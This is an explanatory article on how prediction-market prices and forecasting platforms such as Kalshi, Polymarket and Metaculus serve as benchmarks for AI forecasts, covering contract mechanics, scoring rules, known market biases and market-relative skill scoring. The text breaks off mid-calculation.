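# Markets and prediction platforms as external checks on AI forecasting

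## Why AI forecasts need an outside check, and what the checks are

A probabilistic forecast gives an event a probability between 0 and 1, such as a 0.3 chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. Large language models now produce these forecasts on almost any subject, usually with a few paragraphs of reasoning. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which both existed before these models, have become the main places to find out how good the forecasts are. Traders on prediction markets buy and sell claims on future events, while people on forecasting platforms post probabilities and receive scores.

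AI forecasts need an outside check because they can't be verified when they are made. By contrast, software can check a model's proof line by line, and someone can run a model's program on test cases. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" because the answer doesn't exist at the moment of prediction but will exist later.

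Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to check its forecast. Suppose a model puts the chance of a rate cut at 30%. An economist can catch a wrong inflation figure or meeting date in its reasoning. But even when the facts are right, careful readers can disagree about how much weight each one deserves, so one could arrive at 20% and another at 40%. The written reasoning also may not be what produced the number.

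An AI forecast has to be checked against something outside the system that made it, and there are three such checks. A forecast that a central bank will cut interest rates, for example, can be compared with what the bank does, with the earlier price of a contract that pays if the bank cuts, and with the forecasts that others, particularly humans, made on the same question at about the same time.

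Only the outcome is ground truth, but Levy uses the term more loosely. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the "true answer" could mean the result of the roll, 1 or 0, or the probability, 1/6. Anyone can work out the probability for a die, but nobody can for a rate cut, so Levy substitutes the current price on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and trains models to match it. That may be a sensible way to train, but it is a weaker check than it sounds. Levy's best-known result is that a model with 1.5 billion parameters forecast better than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but "better" here meant closer to the market's probabilities. The small model would have earned the same score if Polymarket's traders had been badly wrong.

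Market prices and human competitors' forecasts both serve as benchmarks for AI forecasts. These benchmarks are indispensable because a model's error against outcomes means little unless we know how hard the questions were. For example, a model can predict next week's weather in the Sahara accurately with little skill, because the weather there changes so little.

### How a contract works

The contracts are binary. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't; a No contract does the reverse. The price of a Yes contract is usually read as the probability of the event, so a price of $0.60 suggests a 60% chance (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026).

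Traders fund the payouts. On Polymarket, one dollar creates one Yes share and one No share. If one trader will pay 60 cents for Yes and another will pay 40 cents for No, their dollar funds the pair, and whoever is right collects all of it. Buyers and sellers set the price between them, unlike at a bookmaker, which sets its own odds. Someone who thinks the chance of Yes is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each Yes share bought at 60 cents, and buying pushes the price up. This trading continues until nobody with money to spare sees a gain worth taking.

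That argument explains why people read the price as a probability, but it doesn't guarantee that the reading is accurate. Fees can distort the price, as can having money locked up until the contract pays. The habits of small traders can also distort it, and the economist Eric Zitzewitz, quoted by Chernikova (2026) in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, mentions the overpricing of longshots. Accuracy also depends on liquidity, which is how much a person can trade before the price moves noticeably. In a thin market, a single enthusiastic buyer can set the price.

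A market price also differs from a poll of the traders because it gives more weight to people who trade more money and trade more often. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The median account made 46 trades, and its average trade was worth $6.50. But 11% of accounts made 1,000 trades or more, so a small minority probably did most of the trading.

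### Four platforms

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, oversees Kalshi's exchange. Polymarket developed as a cryptocurrency platform. Its largest exchange is offshore, and it also has a smaller US exchange that it acquired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026).

Manifold is a prediction market where users trade in mana, a play currency. They can buy mana with real money but cannot convert it to cash, according to Manifold's FAQ. The company also ran sweepstakes markets for a time but closed them in 2025, as it told its investors. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* argues that play money can still give users an incentive because it works as a reputation system, in which a large mana balance is visible evidence that a user was right when others were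 wrong.

Metaculus has no trading. *Predicting the future with the power of the internet* explains that Metaculus users state their probabilities directly, while market users bet that the true chance is higher or lower than the current price. Metaculus scores each user's forecasts and combines them into a community forecast. Stating probabilities directly is convenient for testing an AI, because the model doesn't have to decide how much to stake or find a counterparty.

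The real-money markets have become very large, but their trading volume overstates how much information they provide. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) reports October 2026 volume of $98.15 billion on Kalshi and $14.77 billion on Polymarket's US exchange. Kalshi's volume counts each contract at the dollar it might pay, so a contract bought for one cent counts as a dollar. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on a record Saturday in September, long-odds parlays (bets that pay only if several results all come in) made up 38% of Kalshi's $3.01 billion volume, on stakes of just $4.1 million. Chernikova puts sports and combination contracts at about 85% of the platform's volume, and finance and economics together below 1%. Politics gets more attention in election years, and *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) counts $2.7 billion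 of trading on those elections across the two platforms. Still, anyone who wants to check an AI's view of trade policy will often find much less trading than the total volume suggests.

### Who decides what happened

Somebody has to declare the outcome, and the platforms do this differently. Forecasters call the official decision the resolution.

Each Kalshi contract names the source that will settle it, such as a government data release, and Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that the company determines the result from that source. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi's own markets team makes the final decision and that a board committee can rule on disputes.

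On most Polymarket questions, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to object by posting their own bond. An objection starts a second round of proposals, and a second objection sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a separate protocol's crypto token. Polymarket warns users that the written rules, not the market's title, determine how a question resolves.

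Metaculus staff decide how questions on their platform resolve. On Manifold, the person who created a market resolves it and can use their own judgment, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. The creator can also resolve a Yes/No question to a percentage.

Because of these arrangements, the outcome counts as ground truth only as resolved, and a model can predict events correctly but score badly because it misread the question's rules. If a question asks whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by Friday, and they stop shooting on Thursday without signing anything, a forecast of 0.9 scores very badly. That may be fair, since the rules were available to read, but the score then measures how well the model read the rules as well as how well it predicted events.

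### Scoring a probability

The commonest score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is (p − o)², averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version added up the errors on Yes and on No, which doubles every figure. Some publications still use it, so scores from different places don't always compare.)

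The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the version where lower is better, it is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Here are both scores for two forecasters, one of whom said 0.3 and the other 0.8 about the same event:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
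| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores mostly agree in the middle of the range but diverge near certainty. A forecaster who said 0.99 about something that then failed to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a forecast of 0.999 would have scored only slightly worse. On the logarithmic score, the same change raises the penalty from 4.6 to 6.9, and a forecast of exactly 1 that fails gets an infinite penalty. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which helps explain why, according to *FutureEval*, its program for testing AI forecasters, most developers of winning bots set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' forecasts.

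Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, its expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome matters because a score based on the plain distance would reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and forecasts 0.3 expects an error of 0.42, but forecasting 0 lowers the expected error to 0.30. A model trained or ranked on plain distance would learn to round every forecast to 0 or 1, which would make its probabilities useless.

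Calibration is a narrower property than accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events to which it gave 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Suppose 35% of past questions of some kind resolved Yes. A forecaster who answers 0.35 to every new one, without reading it, will be well calibrated so long as the pattern holds, with a Brier score of about 0.23. An AI should at least beat this base-rate forecast. It is a fairer minimum standard than the 0.25 earned by answering 0.5 every time, since the base rate alone does very well on lopsided questions: if only 5% resolve Yes, always answering 0.05 earns a Brier score just under 0.05. A tester can make a model look better or worse by the choice of base rate, since the rate for "incumbents who win" differs from the rate for "incumbents who win during a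 recession".

### Why one outcome says almost nothing

If the true chance in the earlier example was 30%, the forecaster who said 0.3 was exactly right. But the event still happens three times in ten, and then the forecaster who said 0.8 gets a much better score. Someone who sees only that one event can't tell that the better score went to the worse forecast.

Levy found that single outcomes can be a noisy signal for training models. The experiment used school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The first version rewarded the model for giving the right number. In the second, Levy treated the right number as a percentage chance, drew a Yes or a No at that chance, and based the reward only on the draw. The third rewarded only the correct format. Levy ran the second version twice, with different random draws. One run ended up close to the version trained on the right answers,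 and the other close to the version trained only on format. Most of the difference came from the luck of the draws. This is the case for training on market prices, which are sometimes wrong but less noisy than single outcomes.

Testing forecasters takes many questions, and the closer their forecasts are, the more it takes. If the true chance is 30% each time, the average gap in Brier score between a forecaster who says 30% and one who says 80% reaches twice its standard error after about 14 questions. For forecasters who say 30% and 40%, it takes about 340. The questions must also be independent, so ten contracts on one election night count for far fewer than ten because their outcomes are largely linked. Metaculus plans 300 to 500 questions for a seasonal bot tournament. By this arithmetic, that is about enough to separate forecasters who typically differ by ten percentage points, but too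 few to rank those who differ by two.

There are two ways to test an AI's forecasting. A live evaluation scores forecasts that the model made before anyone knew the outcome, so collecting several hundred resolved questions takes months. A backtest asks the model about past events as if they had not happened yet. It takes an afternoon, but later information may have leaked into the model's answers.

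Human forecasters who are compared with an AI have to be tested live, or through forecasts they recorded at the time, because they can't forget news they have already read. The most famous are the superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered with thousands of volunteers. After each year it grouped roughly the top 2% by accuracy into elite teams. By and large, these people did not fall back toward the average the next year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. The name now covers people selected in the same way, on a long record of unusually accurate forecasts, whatever their profession or subject knowledge.

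Metaculus has a comparable group of hand-picked Pro Forecasters, who answer some of the questions in each season's bot tournament. "Human level" can therefore mean the accuracy of an ordinary participant, of a crowd's combined forecast (usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members), or of a panel of proven forecasters.

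## How closely market prices track the truth

Market prices have a good record as forecasts. The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange that has run markets on US elections since 1988. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a comparison of its prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Newer evidence comes from Polymarket's contracts on whether companies will beat analysts' earnings forecasts. Gomez-Cram, who took part in that research, reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the contracts were right 78% of the time one day before the announcements, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts.

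Market prices can favor the correct outcome without being good probabilities. To be good probabilities, they would have to be calibrated in every subject and at every length of time before the outcome. They fall slightly short of this, which matters to anyone who uses them to judge an AI.

### Why a price can beat most of the traders

Suppose a thousand fans have bought Yes on their own team and pushed its price to 60 cents. A trader who has studied the injury reports thinks the chance is 45% and buys No, which brings the price of Yes back down. The number of fans hardly matters if other traders are willing to bet enough money against them. Gruca and Rietz describe markets like this, where most traders are biased and prone to mistakes but a smaller number of more rational traders set the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that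 the theorems about the wisdom of averaged crowds therefore don't apply to prices, because a price is not an average of what the participants believe.

*Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, a working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, examines how small a group sets prices on Polymarket. The Jerusalem Post reports that its data cover 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. Because thousands of those accounts will make money by luck, the paper compares each account's record with what it would have earned by betting in random directions. Gómez-Cram says that about 3% of accounts profit persistently and generate most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. The majority of accounts supply most of the trading volume, and their losses provide the informed minority's income.

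The skill seems to be at least partly real. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 44% of the skilled accounts still qualified as skilled in a later period, and contrasts this sharply with the record of mutual funds. But the paper notes that the test can't identify what the skill consists of. An account may win because its owner did better research, had inside information or read the resolution rules more carefully.

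In a busy market, an AI's competition is closer to a small group of well-funded specialists than to the public. But those specialists don't cover every question, and they have no reason to make prices perfect. If prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. *ForesightFlow* (2026) applies this argument, made by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, to prediction markets, where some mispricing has to remain to pay for the research. Where few informed traders take part, a bias shared by the others can directly affect the price. For example, *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports as its title finding that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

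### Why a price may differ from a probability

Even a trader who knows the exact probability will leave some wrong prices alone, partly because of fees. Until April 2025, anyone who accepted an offer on Kalshi paid a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At a price of 50 cents, the fee was 1.75 cents, so a trader who knew that the chance was 51% would have lost money on average by buying.

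Longshots can also be overpriced because money stays locked up until the contract pays. Suppose an event a year away has a true chance of 1%, and cash earns 4% in the bank. If the contract trades at 4 cents, a trader can bet against it by buying No at 96 cents, for an expected payout of 99 cents. That gain of about 3% is worse than the bank's, and the price has to rise to nearly 5 cents before the bet is worth making. So a longshot can trade at four times its true probability even when traders are acting sensibly. The problem fades as settlement approaches. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, recall that on InTrade, an earlier exchange, longshots were overpriced when closing was well over ten days away, but contracts near settlement showed no significant error.

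A more basic objection concerns what a price means, even without fees or delays. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) uses the example of a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of power by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents in October 2002. Suppose all traders have the same budget, care only about expected profit, and bet their whole budget on the side they think is underpriced. Each pair of contracts takes 75 cents from a Yes buyer and 25 cents from a No buyer, so three quarters of the money must be on Yes. Since all traders bet the same amount, three quarters of them must think the chance is above 75%.

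The price doesn't show how far above 75% those traders' beliefs are. If they are all barely above 75% and the rest are at zero, the average belief is about 56%. If they are all certain the event will happen and the rest are barely below 75%, the average is about 94%. At a price p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². This range is widest at a price of 50%, where the average belief can be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

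Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the result depends on traders who bet everything they have at the slightest advantage. They assumed instead that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a trader (log utility). A trader with wealth y who believes the chance is q then buys y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales must cancel out across the market, which happens only when p equals the wealth-weighted average belief. This weighting may even make the price more accurate, if people who were right in the past are now richer.

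With other attitudes to risk, the price no longer exactly equals the average belief, but it is usually close. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the gap was typically within one point, though it was larger near 0 and 1 and larger still with risk-neutral traders. They also examined the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on President Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents and 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. Under each combination of assumptions they tried, the average belief consistent with both facts was close to 55%.

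Both sides were arguing about what traders believe. For testing AI forecasts, that matters less than whether prices predict events, which has to be checked against data. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because the case for markets was that the price predicts the event, whatever the average trader thinks.

### Cheap contracts lose more than they should

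The best-documented error is the favorite-longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely outcomes cost too little. Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi in 46,282 contracts that closed before May 2025. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, after fees, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts but persisted in the rest, where there was no sign that more volume made prices more accurate.

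On Polymarket the answer depends on how one counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and worked out what each purchase would have earned if held to settlement. They averaged the results in three ways:

| How purchases are averaged | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
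| --- | --- | --- |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.09% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts, and much worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money. The typical event had no such bias. The −19.35% figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from −47% to +8%, because a few large wins or losses can change it substantially. The classic pattern was clear in politics and crypto but absent in sports.

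These large losses for investors come from small errors in the market's forecasts. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the buyer's money on average, but its price is only two percentage points too high. Across Polymarket purchases below 10 cents, the average pricing error was about a quarter of a percentage point, and whether prices were too high or too low depended on the weighting. Pooled purchases at 90 cents or more won 0.82 percentage points more often than their prices implied, and an error of that size adds less than 0.0001 to a Brier score. An AI could therefore make a good profit by avoiding overpriced longshots and still show almost no advantage in accuracy.

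### Calibration by subject and distance

Larger errors turn up away from the extremes. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, to ask how often events happened at each price. The method turns the price into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and estimates the number by which they have to be multiplied to match what happened. If this number, the slope, is 1, the prices need no stretching. Above 1, prices sit too close to 50%; below 1, they are too extreme. Here are some of the slopes on Kalshi, by the time left before the contract closed:

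| Subject | 3–6 hours | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | Over a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices were the least well calibrated. With a slope of 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closes has about an 83% chance of paying out. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45. Le measured calibration without the slope too, by grouping trades by price and comparing each group's prices with its outcomes. The typical gap was 11.7 percentage points in politics and between 0.7 and 2.2 points in every other subject.

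Political prices nonetheless had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports. They separated likely events from unlikely ones very well but were too close to 50%. Miscalibration accounted for about 0.024 of the 0.119. A program using only the market prices would therefore have beaten the market by moving each price away from 50% by the right amount, and many people would have mistaken the improvement for political insight.

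Correcting every political price by Le's slope might make the benchmark worse. Outcomes within one election are linked, and Le's margins of error grow about fiftyfold when trades on the same event are treated as a cluster. Large trades also dominate the pooled figures. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket, the difference by trade size was too uncertain to rely on. Bürgi and colleagues, who took at most one price a day from each Kalshi contract and weighted all contracts equally, found a weaker favorite-longshot bias in politics than in most other subjects.

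The weather row shows the opposite pattern close to settlement, and a second study traces the error to the high-priced contracts. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, followed contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities, where traders choose among seven to eleven temperature ranges. Two days before the day's peak, the cheapest ranges were slightly overpriced, by about 0.9 points. That error then shrank, but a much larger one appeared among the expensive ranges. Six hours before the peak, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 points less often than their prices implied. Perhaps traders who have watched the unlikely ranges drop out become too sure of the one that remains.

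Prices as a whole still became more accurate as the peak approached, because few fell into the range with the large error. When Qiu and Qiu fitted a correction on earlier months and applied it to July 2026, the scores barely changed. An AI that exploited the overpriced favorites could beat those prices by a wide margin without being noticeably better at forecasting temperatures.

Prices can also be biased toward Yes. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and separated contracts about one company or person from contracts on broad quantities such as inflation or a stock index. In the first group, Yes was overpriced at every price level, not only for longshots. Most of these questions resolve No, but traders who accept offers keep betting on Yes. A forecaster who always gave probabilities slightly below the Yes price would have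 looked skillful on these questions.

### Prices that contradict each other

Prices can also be wrong in a way that is detectable before the outcome is known. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win, and Yes shares in them cost 45, 32 and 20 cents, or 97 cents in total. These prices cannot all match the true probabilities, which must add up to 1. Someone who buys all three shares will receive $1 whoever wins, for a certain profit of 3 cents before fees. This kind of trading, called arbitrage, tends to push the total back toward $1.

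Contradictions can also span separate markets. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, describe a football match with one market on the winner and another on the margin. "Team A wins by at least two goals" can't be more likely than "Team A wins". Such links are hard to find among thousands of markets, so the researchers used a language model to look for them. They estimate that traders extracted about $40 million from both kinds of contradiction on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025.

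The size of an inconsistency is a poor guide to whether anyone will remove it, because traders may have to wait for their profit. If the three-candidate race ends in a year, a 3% profit is again less than a bank would pay in interest. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, were able to test how much the wait matters. When Yes prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by buying No on several candidates, and Polymarket has a tool that immediately converts those contracts into cash plus Yes on the remaining candidates. It has no such tool for when Yes prices add up to less than $1, as in the 97-cent example, so the trader has to hold the set until settlement.

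Contradictions that the tool could resolve were much rarer, and the limited data suggest they also disappeared faster. Of the $1.12 million in profit that Gebele and colleagues identified, $1.086 million came through the tool and only $32,000 from complete sets held to settlement. Their total is far below the $40 million that Saguillo and colleagues reported, partly because they counted a narrower set of strategies and required stricter evidence, including purchases within about ten seconds of a conversion.

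Anyone testing an AI against a market should rescale related prices to add up to 1 before using them as probabilities, as Qiu and Qiu did with their temperature ranges. Otherwise a model can gain a small advantage over the market just by making its own probabilities add up to 1.

### Thin markets and inflated volume

Most contracts attract little money. In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data, the average contract had $61,977 staked on it, but the median had only $8,982. The mean was higher because the top tenth of contracts averaged about $526,000. Both figures overstate the stakes on a typical contract, since the researchers excluded those below $1,000. Polymarket's volume is just as concentrated, with 1% of events accounting for 64% of it, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

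In a thin market, the price can be unclear. Bürgi and colleagues show the prices of a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise more than 0.3% in April 2025, six days before the figure came out. The last trade was at 28 cents, and Kalshi displayed 28%. But the cheapest Yes on offer cost 32 cents, with only $33.60 worth available, and the cheapest No cost 72 cents. A model's forecast of 31% would have been three points above the displayed price but consistent with every available price, because neither Yes nor No would have had an expected profit at that probability.

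Trading volume is a weak guide to which markets are reliable. On Kalshi, it is only weakly related to bias. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) also summarizes a comparison of platforms by Clinton and Huang. In the 2024 US election cycle, 93% of markets on PredictIt, where stakes were capped, predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had the most volume. The platforms may have offered questions of different difficulty, so this doesn't show that higher volume makes markets less accurate, but it does suggest that high volume doesn't guarantee accuracy.

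Some of the volume may also come from wash trading, in which someone trades with their own accounts, or with a partner's, so that the market looks busy while nobody takes on any risk. To limit its influence on their Polymarket results, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe removed buyers who dealt mostly with a handful of other accounts. This filter removed 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money. Neither figure measures wash trading exactly, because the filter misses wash traders who spread their activity over many accounts and removes honest buyers who have made only one or two trades.

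Wash trades add no information and don't necessarily distort the price, but they make a neglected market look well watched to a tester. The money available near the current price, on both sides, is a better sign than trading volume because it shows how much it would cost someone to move the price, by mistake or on purpose.

### Prices that contain secrets

Unlike the errors described so far, inside information makes markets harder to beat, for reasons unrelated to judgment. In early 2026 Kalshi had a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bartlett and O'Hara recount The Wall Street Journal's finding that his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event and that fraternity members bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to about 30, and the contract resolved No.

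An AI that had read everything public and answered 70% throughout would have a Brier score of 0.49 on this question, while a forecast equal to the later price of 30% would score 0.09. The AI could have weighed the evidence well and still received the worse score, because only people who knew the family or the fraternity had access to the decisive fact. It could also have received the better score without any insight of its own by copying the price.

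Nobody knows how common insider trading is on prediction markets. Bartlett and O'Hara cite an estimate by Mitts and Ofir of about $143 million in anomalous profits, from a screen of more than 210,000 suspicious account-market pairs on Polymarket and Kalshi. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) instead counts $8 billion in trading volume on Polymarket markets where one person or a small group in a military, executive branch or central bank decides the outcome. That figure measures the opportunity for insider trading, and most of the trading was presumably by people without inside information.

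The study of the informed minority flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and went quiet afterward, crypto.news reports. Dollar for dollar, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders, but they were concentrated in too few events to explain the platform's overall accuracy. Insiders are thus a serious problem for comparisons on particular questions, such as a military strike or a celebrity's plans, but probably a minor one in an average over thousands of varied questions.

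### When a price is hard to beat

A price is a demanding benchmark when a contract settles within days, depends on public, widely followed information, and has real money offered on both sides at nearly the same price. Sports and crypto contracts on Kalshi come closest to meeting these conditions. Their average calibration errors were below one percentage point, so no simple adjustment of the price would have improved the forecast much. To beat such prices consistently, an AI would need information that traders had missed or a better way of weighing what they knew.

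A price is a weak benchmark when traders have little reason to correct it. This is usually true of contracts with only a few dozen trades and longshots that won't settle for a year. Political prices well before the event may also be weak, even in large markets, if Le's result holds up in future elections. Beating such prices is meaningful only if the model also beats them after a mechanical correction for their known biases, fitted on earlier questions.

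Where insiders trade, comparing a model's forecasts with market prices can overstate or understate the model's skill. Before insiders arrive, the price of a contract about one person tends to be too high because the public likes to bet on Yes, so a model could beat it by always guessing low. After they arrive, the price may reflect a fact that no public source contains, so a model could lose to it despite making the best possible use of the news.

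## How an AI forecast is scored against a market

Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents and an AI gives the event an 80% chance. If the event happens, the market price has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the AI has (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so the AI beat the market by 0.12. The AI's market-relative skill is the average of this difference over many questions. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) propose ranking AI forecasters on Polymarket questions by this average, which they call the Alpha Score.

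Let p be the AI's forecast, c the contract price at the same moment, and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

skill = (c − Y)² − (p − Y)²

Now let q be the true probability of the event. The AI's expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), by the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, and the price's is (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The q(1 − q) terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves

expected skill = (c − q)² − (p − q)²

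The AI has positive expected skill exactly when its forecast is closer than the market price to the true probability, q. Computing the score doesn't require q, which nobody knows for a real question. An AI that copies the price scores zero on every question.

Subtracting the market's score also removes much of the effect of luck. If the true chance is 80% and the AI forecasts 80%, its Brier score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the market price is 75 cents, the difference between the AI's score and the market's has a standard deviation of only 0.04, because a surprising outcome raises both scores by similar amounts.

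Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also split the advantage into two parts. An AI can beat the market because its probabilities are better calibrated, or because it better separates the events that happen from those that don't. Reporting the two parts separately is useful because stretching political prices away from 50%, as described earlier, can improve only the calibration part.

### Matching the times

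The market price has to come from the same time as the forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models with Manifold's traders, and its main comparison uses the last price on or before each model's training cutoff. It avoids the final price because that reflects everything traders learned up to resolution.

Even a few days' difference in a market price's age can change its score. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 questions every two weeks, half of them from forecasting platforms. Many systems see a market price that is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared this price with the price on the due date for 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the newer one had a score of 0.0767. A program that looked up and submitted the newer price would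 have beaten the older one by 0.0076 without any judgment of its own.

When forecasts change over time, averaging a forecaster's daily scores within each question and then across questions can also distort the results. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that this method can reward forecasts far from what the forecaster believes. In its example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. If it resolves Yes, the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it resolves No, the same forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score, so forecasting too high in those weeks barely lowers the score. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks, although the true chance is 10%. Giving each day's forecast equal weight, however long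 its question stays open, removes this incentive.

### Using the price instead of the outcome

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so a forecast p can instead be scored by (p − c)², its squared distance from the market price c. Levy's training experiments similarly rewarded models for matching Polymarket. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that ForecastBench used the human crowd's forecast as the standard on unresolved questions.

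This reverses the incentive to find the market's mistakes. Here is how three forecasts fare when the price is 50 cents but the true chance is 80%:

| Forecast | Squared distance from price (lower is better) | Expected market-relative skill (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, copied from the price | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, the true probability | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| 0.2, wrong in the other direction | 0.09 | −0.27 |

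The copier gets a perfect score, and the forecaster who is exactly right does no better than the one who is badly wrong.

Scoring against the price isn't always this bad. The squared distance expands to

(p − c)² = (p − q)² + (c − q)² − 2(p − q)(c − q)

The first term is the forecaster's own error, and the second is the market's error, which is the same for everyone who answers the question. If the forecaster's errors are unrelated to the market's, the last term averages to zero, and scoring against the price ranks forecasters correctly over many questions, probably with less noise than scoring against outcomes. But a forecaster who shares the market's errors gets a better score as a result. Language models use much of the same news as traders, and sometimes the price itself, so their errors are likely to be related to the market's.

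Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a system's edge over the human crowd instead. Testers could then show the AI past market prices, since repeating them would give it no edge.

### How many questions a small advantage needs

Now consider an AI that correctly gives an event a 55% chance when the price is 50 cents. Its skill score is +0.0475 if the event happens and −0.0525 if it doesn't. The average is

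0.55 × 0.0475 − 0.45 × 0.0525 = 0.0025

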